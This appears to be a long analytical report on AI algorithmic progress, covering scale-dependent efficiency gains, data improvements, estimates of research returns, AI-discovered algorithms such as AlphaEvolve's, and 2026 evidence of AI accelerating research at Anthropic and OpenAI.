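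Multiplying the effects of the individual changes suggested that a modern model would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the standard network for language before 2017. But when Gundlach and colleagues tested all the changes together, the gain was only 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for changes they hadn't tested, including better data, raised the total to about 76-fold, roughly 1/290 of the figure they were trying to explain.

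They found most of the missing gain in scale-dependent improvements. The largest was replacing the LSTM with the transformer. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, whereas a transformer can compare each token directly with earlier ones. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM in small training runs and 29 times as efficient in runs about 27 times larger.

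This happened because extra computation helped the transformer more. For both networks, the loss followed the formula

L = 1.9 + aC^(−α)

where C is the training computation, a is a constant and 1.9 is roughly the lowest loss that any model could reach on that text. The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a transformer trained with computation C, an LSTM therefore needs computation proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The transformer's advantage is the ratio of the two, which grows as C^0.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's computation makes its advantage about 2.4 times as large.

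The other scale-dependent improvement was a better rule for choosing a model's size. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most of any extra computation into more parameters. With ten times as much computation, developers following their rule would train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that developers should instead increase model size and text about equally, each by a factor of roughly 3.2 for the same tenfold increase. The two rules give similar results for moderately sized models but different ones for very large models. Later work traced Kaplan's error partly to the small models in the original experiments, so developers needed large training runs both to discover the better rule and to benefit from it.

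Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to 2023 training budgets of about 10^22 FLOP. At that scale, the switch to the transformer gave a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla rule 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The first two gains, which depend on scale, make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and the difference could come from better data, improvements the study left out, or errors in the extrapolation.

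Those errors could be large. The biggest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the final runs took three days on eight chips. The 2023 budgets were about 100,000 times larger than the largest runs. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% narrower or wider, the total could be anywhere from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold, even if the measured results for small runs stayed the same. Researchers have also spent far less time learning how to scale up LSTMs than transformers, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

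The finding that a few changes matter much more at scale is more certain than the exact total. Gundlach and colleagues may even have understated this effect, because they assumed that mixture-of-experts designs, which run only part of a network for each token, always double efficiency. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the advantage kept growing with scale. One estimated a sevenfold advantage for runs of 10^22 FLOP, and the other a 20-fold advantage for runs of only 10^20 FLOP.

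### How hardware growth can look like algorithmic progress

If nobody had a new idea about language models after 2017, and companies simply trained larger and larger transformers, each year's model would still have a bigger advantage over an LSTM trained to the same standard. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this advantage grows by about 63% a year when budgets grow at their historical pace. After six years it would be about 19 times as large. A study that used the LSTM as its baseline would count that increase as algorithmic progress, while one that compared each transformer with the previous year's would find no progress.

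Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that scale-dependence explains most of the gain measured in Ho's 2024 study. One commenter on the post wasn't convinced. The study included models of many sizes from each period, so the commenter thought its statistics should have shown if later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same computation. But size and date were so closely correlated in the data that the study couldn't separate their effects very well, and Ho now accepts that scale-dependence probably explains much of the measured gain.

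Forethought estimates the size of this effect from figures in an earlier version of Gundlach's paper. Training runs grew between 2017 and 2025, and efficiency rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. If runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Nearly all of that 155-fold gain came from the transformer, so progress at a fixed size has been much slower since the transformer was introduced.

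A take-off on fixed hardware wouldn't benefit from this automatic growth, but the transformer's full value at a given scale is still a real algorithmic gain. A company still using LSTMs on 2023 chips in 2023 could have become hundreds of times as efficient by switching to transformers, without buying new hardware. If an AI company in 2026 found an equally large improvement, its largest training runs would get the full benefit immediately. However, nobody knows whether such improvements exist at today's scale, or whether researchers could find them without larger experiments.

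*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that the past may also be misleading because researchers, knowing that budgets were growing, may have developed methods that favour large runs. If budgets stopped growing, researchers could look for methods that work better at the existing size. The NanoGPT speedrun is the closest thing to a test of this, but its gain of about 1.6-fold a year came from a tiny model and a fixed dataset.

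### Better data

The fixed dataset matters because a lot of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better training text. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* presents AI researcher Beren Millidge's objection to using "algorithmic progress" for everything that growth in computation doesn't explain. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages. They now carefully select and rewrite text, generate more of it with AI models, and pay experts to write examples. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data.

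In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested this directly. They took one publicly available model design and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and gave them ten fairly easy tests. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one was worth a 12-fold increase in training compute, compared with 3.7-fold for the same switch in model design.

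Together, the new data and the new design gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying their separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would have given 44-fold. As in Gundlach's experiments, combining separately measured improvements exaggerates the total. Patel and Han also warn that data quality may matter less at the frontier. A small model has little capacity to spend on bad text, but a very large one may do better with more text, even if much of it is poor. They tested only public data, most of it selected from the same collection of web pages, so the results leave out the expensive private data that companies use.

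Byrnes divides progress in language models into five kinds:

- Changes to the core learning method. Apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, Byrnes guesses that these have been worth less than tenfold since 2018, or roughly 30% a year.
- Methods that let models handle much longer texts, which are important but hard to express as an efficiency gain.
- Optimisations for particular chips. These take constant work, but they have a ceiling, since a chip can't be more than 100% busy.
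- Better data, including distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output.
- New kinds of training, such as the methods that teach models to reason, which add abilities instead of making old ones cheaper.

As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while training nanochat cost $73 seven years later, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware could account for a factor of 6, better learning methods for 5, optimisations for 2.5 and better data for 8. However, Byrnes chose these factors to fit the 600-fold total and has no experience of training language models.

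Some readers thought the figure for learning methods was too low. One listed more than a dozen techniques in recent DeepSeek and Kimi models that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, including the Muon optimiser, which the commenter estimated gives about a twofold gain by itself. A member of Gundlach's team replied that the paper covers only 2012 to the first half of 2023. The paper therefore can't show how much methods have improved since then.

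Distillation can make progress look faster than it is. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of the training computation, but that 3% excludes training the larger model. Distillation reduces the computation needed for existing abilities, which would let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, but it does less to improve the best model.

Other data improvements might suit automated research well. Patel and Han report AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that AI systems could test data by training small models on different selections and comparing the results. But filtering the same web pages can only help so much, and further progress may depend on whether AI-generated text is a good substitute for new human text. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would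 slow an AI-driven acceleration but not stop it.

### Two estimates of r

In 2025, Ho and Whitfill estimated r for AI in two ways. In the first, they measured research effort by the number of papers published each year and applied the Bayesian method to computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards) and language models. The central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, and the highest was for language models. These estimates were so uncertain that the true values could easily be above or below 1.

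The number of papers is a weak measure of research effort here, because researchers borrow ideas from other fields. For instance, the transformer relies on residual connections, which are shortcuts between a network's layers. These came from computer vision, so a count of language papers leaves out the people who invented them.

Ho and Whitfill therefore made another estimate of r using data from OpenAI, whose staff grew about 2.3-fold a year between 2022 and 2025 and whose spending on computation grew about 3.7-fold. They gave computation two thirds of the weight, roughly its share of the research budget, which makes total research input grow about 3.2-fold a year. Efficiency grew about threefold a year by the estimate they used, so r was about 0.95. Correcting for the fixed supply of chips in a software-only take-off would lower it further.

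This is just under the threshold, but it depends almost entirely on the assumed rate of progress. The table shows the result for other estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency, with OpenAI's research input still growing 3.2-fold a year.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.6-fold | 0.4 |
| Forethought, training runs of fixed size | 1.9-fold | 0.6 |
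| Gundlach and colleagues, growing runs | 2.1-fold | 0.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill's assumption | 3-fold | 0.95 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 1.6 |
| Epoch AI, best guess for all training | 10-fold | 2.0 |

The comparison is rough because these estimates cover different years, and some begin long before 2022. But it shows why Ho's review reaches no firm conclusion. Raising the rate of progress from threefold to tenfold makes an explosion look much more likely, but removing the gains from larger training runs makes it look less likely. On balance, Ho thinks scale-dependence makes an explosion less likely than it seemed before.

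The measure of effort is just as uncertain. Counting only OpenAI's staff, and not its chips, would raise r from 0.95 to 1.3. OpenAI also represents the whole field poorly, because it was growing quickly from a small base, as Intel was in the 1970s. Ho and Whitfill point out that academic research, which OpenAI also draws on, has probably grown more slowly. Including it would lower the estimated growth in effort and raise r.

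### How many person-years?

No one has published a total for the research effort behind language models, but we can make a rough estimate for 2012 to 2023.

Counting only the most successful work greatly understates the research effort behind each doubling in training efficiency. The paper that introduced the transformer has eight authors, and the Chinchilla paper has 22. If each of them spent half a year on the work, that is 15 person-years. By Gundlach's estimate, the two discoveries made training about 1,300 times as efficient at 2023 budgets, which is just over ten doublings, so each doubling took about 1.5 person-years. But this leaves out the people who developed the ideas that the transformer combined, and everyone who tried to replace or improve the LSTM and failed. Gundlach and colleagues note that many LSTM variants brought little benefit.

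A laboratory's payroll covers failed research as well as successful research. OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries in 2024. At an assumed average of $500,000 per person, that paid for 1,400 person-years of work. If staff had always grown 2.3-fold a year, the company would have used about 1,000 person-years by the end of 2023. Growth was probably slower in the early years, so the real total was probably somewhat higher. Only some of these people worked on better training methods or data, and several other companies were doing similar research.

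To estimate the research effort outside the leading laboratories, we can start with the roughly 200 papers that supplied the models for Ho's 2024 study. We suppose that half were written outside those laboratories, and that each took six authors three months, or 1.5 person-years. These papers describe only a small part of what people tried, so the estimate should also include dead ends. It should include upstream work too, such as research on computer vision, optimisers and programming tools.

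| Person-years, 2012–2023 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratories, including dead ends | 600 | 1,500 | 5,000 |
| Other research described in the papers | 50 | 150 | 300 |
| Dead ends in other research | 50 | 450 | 2,700 |
| Upstream work | 0 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Total | 700 | 3,100 | 16,000 |
| Per doubling, for a 22,000-fold gain | 50 | 215 | 1,100 |
| Per doubling, for a 76-fold gain | 110 | 500 | 2,600 |

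The middle case assumes that 30% of laboratory staff worked on training, and that the leading laboratories together did five times as much research as OpenAI. The low case assumes 20% and three times as much, and the high case 50% and ten times as much. For each hour of work described in an outside paper, the low, middle and high cases add one, three and nine hours of dead ends. Upstream work adds nothing in the low case, an amount equal to about half the other work in the middle case, and an amount equal to all of it in the high case. All these figures are guesses, and together they make the high total more than 20 times the low one.

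The last two rows show how the result depends on the scale of training. A 22,000-fold gain is about 14.4 doublings, but the 76-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could account for in small training runs is only 6.2, so by that measure each doubling took more than twice as much work. For a company that already has an enormous number of chips, the gain in large runs is more relevant. With Gundlach and colleagues' figure of 3,360-fold for 2023 budgets, the middle case is about 265 person-years per doubling.

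Failed ideas in this field can be unusually expensive. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A laboratory may therefore run several increasingly large experiments before discovering that an idea doesn't work. Payrolls include the researchers' time on those experiments but not the cost of the chips.

Recent doublings have also taken much more work than the average since 2012. Under the middle case's assumptions, the leading laboratories put about 2,100 person-years into better training in 2024, more than in all the years up to 2023 combined. If efficiency rose sixfold that year, each doubling took about 800 person-years, compared with about 100 person-years of laboratory work before. If it rose threefold, each took about 1,300. Some of this work went into teaching models to reason, which the efficiency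 estimates only partly capture, so the true number of person-years per doubling in 2024 may be lower. The 2024 figure is still a better guide than the long-run average to how much work the next doubling would take.

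## Algorithms discovered by AI: AlphaEvolve, matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform

People did nearly all the work behind the gains in language models up to 2024. AI systems have since begun to discover algorithms, including some that people had failed to find for decades. But most of the celebrated discoveries don't make AI cheaper to train or run, which an algorithm must do to contribute directly to a take-off.

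### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve is a system for improving computer programs, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve can change, and writes an automatic test that gives each version a score. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop that follows:

1. AlphaEvolve picks a program from its database of earlier attempts, along with a few others as inspiration.
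2. A language model reads these programs and their scores, and proposes a change to the code.
3. The test runs the changed program and scores it.
4. The new program goes into the database, where a high score makes it a likely starting point for further changes.

The test filters out the language model's mistakes because bad suggestions get bad scores. To save computation, AlphaEvolve can try each program on easy cases first and drop the ones that fail. It needs thousands of suggestions for a problem, whereas DeepMind's previous system, FunSearch, needed millions. Novikov and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve did better with better language models, so progress in AI makes this kind of search more productive.

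### What it saved at Google

Training Gemini, Google's language model, involves multiplying large matrices, which are grids of numbers. The chips split each multiplication into smaller pieces, and the best size for the pieces depends on the shape of the matrices and the chip. AlphaEvolve found a rule for choosing the size that made the multiplications 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

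The two figures imply that the operation took only about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. As in the NanoGPT speedrun, doubling training efficiency takes about 70 successive 1% cuts in training time, which would have to come from many different parts of the system. If AlphaEvolve found one a month, a doubling would take nearly six years. By comparison, the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for language models equals about 180 such cuts a year, or one every two days.

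Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve replaced "several months of dedicated engineering effort" with days of automated experiments. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), puts the human effort at weeks. A doubling requires about 70 gains of 1%, which would take 23 person-years at four months per gain, or about 5 at four weeks per gain. Both figures are far below the rough estimate of 800 person-years for a doubling at the leading laboratories in 2024, but engineers would probably run out of code to tune long before the seventieth gain.

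AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. In another test, it achieved a 32% speed-up in a heavily optimised version of attention, the operation a transformer uses to relate tokens to one another. Novikov and colleagues described the gains to AI development as "moderate" and wrote that each round of using AlphaEvolve to improve its next version took months.

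A year later, AlphaEvolve was a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). In two days, it found better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, which had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers. That is far more than the 1% gain for Gemini, but Klarna's code had probably received less expert tuning, and DeepMind was choosing its best examples. The review gives no new figure for Gemini's training time.

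Other developers have copied the method. *CodeEvolve (2025)* describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers in July 2026 (InfoQ, *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service*, 2026), though customers still have to write their own tests.

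### Fifty years of matrix multiplication

The rule sped up Gemini's training without reducing the amount of arithmetic. Mathematicians have been trying to reduce the arithmetic in matrix multiplication since 1969. It is one of the most valuable operations to improve because it makes up most of the computation in a neural network.

The ordinary way to multiply two matrices with n rows and n columns takes about n³ multiplications. For two-by-two matrices, that is eight. Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven multiplications but more additions. A large matrix can be treated as a two-by-two matrix whose entries are smaller matrices, so the saving applies again at every level. The number of operations then grows as n^2.81 instead of n³. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω (omega), is the lowest power of n that any method can approach.

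| Year | Who lowered the exponent | Exponent | Increase in work when n doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Ordinary method | 3 | 8-fold |
| 1969 | Strassen | 2.81 | 7-fold |
| 1979 | Bini, Capovani, Romani and Lotti | 2.78 | 6.9-fold |
| 1981 | Schönhage | 2.52 | 5.7-fold |
| 1987 | Strassen | 2.48 | 5.6-fold |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.3755 | 5.2-fold |
| 2025 | Alman and colleagues | 2.3713 | 5.2-fold |
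| 2026 | OpenAI's AI | 2.25 | 4.8-fold |

People made almost no progress after 1990. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives the last human record for the exponent as 2.371177, only about 0.004 below Coppersmith and Winograd's figure. For matrices with 10,000 rows, that difference would save about 4% of the work if the two methods were otherwise equally efficient.

Computers never run most of these algorithms, because the exponent describes only how the work grows, not the constant factor that multiplies it. For example, a method that takes 10^30 × n^2.25 steps would beat the ordinary n³ method only when n is above 10^40, and a matrix that size has about as many entries as there are atoms in the observable universe. Computer scientists call such algorithms "galactic". Strassen's original method is the main exception, and some programs use it for large matrices.

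AlphaEvolve worked on a smaller version of the problem, multiplying two four-by-four matrices. Using Strassen's method twice takes 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a way to do it in 48 for complex numbers, the first improvement in 56 years. This saves 2% of the multiplications and implies an exponent of about 2.79 for large matrices, well above the human record (lower is better). The discovery drew far more attention than the rule for splitting up Gemini's multiplications, but the rule, not the discovery, cut Gemini's training time.

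### Were those decades a dead end?

No one has published an estimate of how much work went into fast matrix multiplication, but it was probably several hundred person-years. Roughly 15 papers by people lowered the exponent. If each had three authors who spent a year on it, the successes took 45 person-years. Adding ten hours of failed attempts and supporting theory for every successful hour gives about 500. As a check, the equivalent of five people working full-time from 1969 to 2026 would have done 285 person-years of work, ten people 570, and twenty people 1,140.

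Nearly all of this research after Strassen's first paper produced no gain in practical use, and in that sense was a dead end. But most of these mathematicians wanted to know the true exponent rather than speed up software. Their work also contributed to the AI discovery, because OpenAI's proof relied on a theory that Strassen published in 1988.

Including this research makes little difference to an estimate of r for AI, because it amounts to only about ten person-years a year. The leading laboratories probably put about 2,000 person-years into improving training in 2024.

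### OpenAI's results in 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results found by its AI. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, called it "surely one of the biggest days in mathematical history". One result lowered the exponent of matrix multiplication to 2.25, nearly 30 times the improvement people had made since 1990. On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that no algorithm can have a lower exponent. Many researchers had expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026).

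OpenAI's October proof showed that such algorithms exist but did not construct one. Pass then worked out an explicit algorithm, but its constants are "enormous", so it is galactic too. Even if its constant were as small as the previous record-holder's, it would be only about three times as fast for matrices with 10,000 rows.

The October release also included a faster Fourier transform. The Fourier transform splits a signal into its frequencies, and medical scanners, audio software and mobile phones depend on it. Computing it directly on n samples takes about n² steps. The fast Fourier transform, published in 1965, takes about n log n, which for a million samples means about 20 million steps instead of a trillion. Nobody had found a method whose number of steps grew more slowly with n.

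OpenAI's algorithm takes about n(log n)^(1−ε) steps, where ε (epsilon) is 10^−13 according to *Faster Fourier Transform* (Cook, 2026). For a million samples, this would save only about three steps in every ten trillion, even if the constant factors were the same. Cook judges the result to be "of absolutely no practical value, for now".

The saving for multiplying two whole numbers is even smaller. David Harvey, who helped devise the previous best algorithm, discusses OpenAI's method in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm (Harvey, 2026)*. The previous algorithm took about n log n steps for n-digit binary numbers, which most experts thought was the best possible. The new one has an ε of 2^−182, so it would save less than one step in 10^54 for numbers a trillion digits long.

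Harvey nevertheless calls this a "gobsmackingly enormous improvement". Theorists compare algorithms as n grows without limit, and by that measure the gain is far larger than the gains from previous decades of work on the problem. A study that counted steps, as Sherry and Thompson's did, could record major progress in all three problems even if no program ran faster.

In November, OpenAI proved that a linear circuit, the standard theoretical model, can compute the Fourier transform of n samples in about n times the square root of log n steps, and that no linear circuit can do much better. Each step multiplies two earlier values by fixed numbers and adds the results. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, calculates that in practice this could reduce the number of steps by at most a factor of the square root of log n, which is between four and five for a million samples.

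A real gain would probably be much smaller, if there were one at all. The model leaves out the time spent moving data in and out of memory, which is most of the running time of real Fourier transforms, and the constants for the new method are unknown. Maier expects scanners and audio software to keep using the 1965 algorithm.

### Finding an algorithm and saving computation

These results show that AI can find algorithms that experts had missed for decades, and even ones they thought impossible, but not that AI now needs less computation to run. In the growth equation, A rises only when a method saves computation on real chips, at the sizes people use, and in an operation that takes up a substantial share of the total. The new matrix and Fourier algorithms don't save computation on real chips. AlphaEvolve's rule for Gemini does, at the sizes people use, but the operation it speeds up is a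 small share of the total, so a 23% gain in that operation became a 1% gain overall. According to *What AI math is like (vitalik.eth, 2026)*, most but not all of AI's recent algorithmic discoveries appear to be galactic, meaning that they save computation only on problems too large to arise in practice.

Aaronson knows of no direct practical uses for the October results, but he expects some to emerge once mathematicians understand the ideas behind them, which may take a long time. Harvey is one of the few people who fully understand the previous multiplication algorithm, yet after two weeks of hard work he understood only a small part of the new paper. The AI model he asked for help seemed to absorb it in minutes, so AI systems may be the first to put such ideas to use.

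The November proofs also limit future progress. If the exponent can't go below 2.25, no algorithm can multiply large matrices in almost as few operations as it takes to read them. But this doesn't limit AI training as a whole, because developers can also design networks that need fewer multiplications, such as mixture-of-experts models.

### Which AI research has a quick test?

AlphaEvolve works only on problems with an automatic test, which Novikov and colleagues consider its main limitation. A computer can also check a mathematical proof line by line, so an AI can try many approaches and detect when one has worked. Some problems in AI research can be tested automatically, but many of the most important ones are harder to test.

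| Research problem | Available test | What the test leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Faster code for a particular chip | Time the code and check its output | Very little |
| Better settings for a small model | Train the model for a few minutes | Whether they help larger models |
| Better training data | Train small models on different selections | Whether large models benefit equally |
| A new design for the largest models | Run a series of increasingly large training runs | Whether the benefit continues at full size |
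| Better judgement about what to research | Wait for the research to succeed or fail | How much was luck |

The first two rows describe most of what AI agents have achieved so far, including their records in the speedrun. The largest gains in language models, from the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, belong nearer the bottom of the table, because much of their value appeared only in large training runs. Novikov and colleagues think it is practical for AlphaEvolve to use about 100 hours of computation to test each candidate. Testing several thousand candidates would then take hundreds of thousands of hours. Testing each one in a full-scale training run, which takes millions of chip-hours, would be impossible.

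Even a test that runs quickly can take people a long time to write. DeepMind set up most of its mathematical experiments within hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking (2026)* describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. A count of the human effort behind AI's discoveries should include those months, and a fully automated laboratory would have to do that work itself.

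## Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026: AI speeding up its own development

No laboratory has automated all of its research, but by autumn 2026 AI was doing enough of the work at Anthropic and OpenAI for outsiders to look for an effect on the pace of progress. The two companies are therefore the first real-world test of whether better AI leads to faster AI research.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

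The most detailed evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). At Anthropic's invitation, METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal records of test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The work took 11 weeks and a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

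METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. On a scale like the one Ho and colleagues built in 2025, each extra point is equivalent to multiplying training compute by the same factor, so gaining points twice as fast squares the yearly multiple. If a year's progress was equivalent to a 10-fold increase in training compute, doubling the pace would make it equivalent to a 100-fold increase.

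Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

Adding other developers' models to the analysis lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its competitors do. The tests also have few hard questions left. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also found that the research abilities of the public models METR evaluates are getting harder to measure as they grow.

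METR guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. People were still essential because AI couldn't yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

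Outsiders can't check the 80%, because Anthropic used its right to redact the assessment to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. The redactions include METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, which an economist would need to calculate r. Even with full access, the answer might not have been clear. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it.

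Anthropic had been more cautious in public, writing in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR also considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

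### Other explanations for Anthropic's speed-up

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), argues that the unreleased models in METR's data continue the steeper trend, which rules out a single jump when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. The public models' scores alone could fit that pattern. Including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

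A mixture of the two is harder to rule out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that a jump at Mythos fits well if progress afterwards is also 1.63 times as fast as before. Mythos replaced Opus as Anthropic's largest model family, so some of the jump may have come from size. On this reading, progress did speed up, but by less than METR's straight line suggests.

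Another possibility is that Anthropic was late to adopt a training method that had already sped up OpenAI's progress. In a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after METR's assessment came out, the LessWrong contributor nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Companies train these models by reinforcement learning to work through problems. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Each company has had only one such speedup, and AI agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's.

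Epoch AI had found that the earlier acceleration coincided with reasoning models, greater use of reinforcement learning and more computation per answer. The acceleration appeared in three of the four measures Epoch AI examined. The exception was a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, a setting that recent training hadn't targeted.

If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's scores reflect a valuable change of method rather than a loop in which AI speeds up its own improvement. METR has seen internal data on reinforcement learning that nostalgebraist hasn't, and it still attributes most of the current pace to AI, which is a reason to give its judgement some weight. But the public scores alone are consistent with either explanation.

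### Why doubling progress takes more than doubling labour

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI did double the pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

AI capabilities depend on both algorithms and the size of training runs, and researchers speed up only the algorithms. If each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, doubling the total while training runs grow as before would require three units from algorithms. If algorithms used to supply two thirds of the progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

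Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of research compute. The exponent on labour, λ in the growth equation, is then 0.5. Without extra compute, doubling the speed takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

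That would be enough to start the acceleration, but not to sustain it, because researchers who work faster also use up the easy improvements faster. After several months, Cotra estimates, the necessary speed-up may have reached about tenfold. Other published estimates are lower:

| Estimate | Speed-up of research labour | Resulting speed-up of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 4-fold | 1.75-fold |
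| Thomas Kwa of METR | 3.5-fold | 2-fold |
| Cotra, when the acceleration began | 4- to 9-fold | 2-fold |
| Cotra, by November 2026 | about 10-fold | 2-fold |

The first row comes from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Ryan Greenblatt, and the second from a July note by METR (2026). Kwa's figure seems to be for research progress alone, excluding the growth of training runs, which would explain why it is lower than the others.

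Estimates of the actual speed-up vary even more. Greenblatt thought AI was making Anthropic's staff about 1.55 times as productive when Mythos appeared. In a survey of technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. By November, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting a roughly 12-fold speed-up, close to Cotra's estimate. People are poor judges of their own productivity, though, and METR suspects that even the survey's lower figures are too high.

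Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside. Unlike having ten times as many researchers, this avoids the stepping-on-toes effect. Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have given Anthropic the same result.

These estimates mean that, from 2026 onwards, payrolls are no longer a usable measure of research effort at the leading laboratories. If the number of staff stayed the same, doubling the pace of progress would halve the human hours behind each gain. But if AI made research labour ten times as productive, the total work behind each gain, measured in hours of unaided human research, would rise fivefold. An estimate of r from staff numbers would include the faster progress but leave out most of the extra labour, so it would be far too high.

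### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI released a different kind of evidence in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki explaining that he wanted laboratories to use the measure in shared safety standards, and that he decided this outweighed the disadvantage of showing competitors where OpenAI stood.

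*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months to November, compared with 0.07 over the previous three and a quarter years.

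With ordinary growth in training runs, the fall in loss should have slowed. In the formula that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to transformers, each tenfold increase in training compute removes about 19% of the remaining gap between a model's loss and the lowest possible loss. Each further increase therefore reduces loss by less, because the gap is smaller. A steeper fall needs better methods, much faster growth in training runs, or both.

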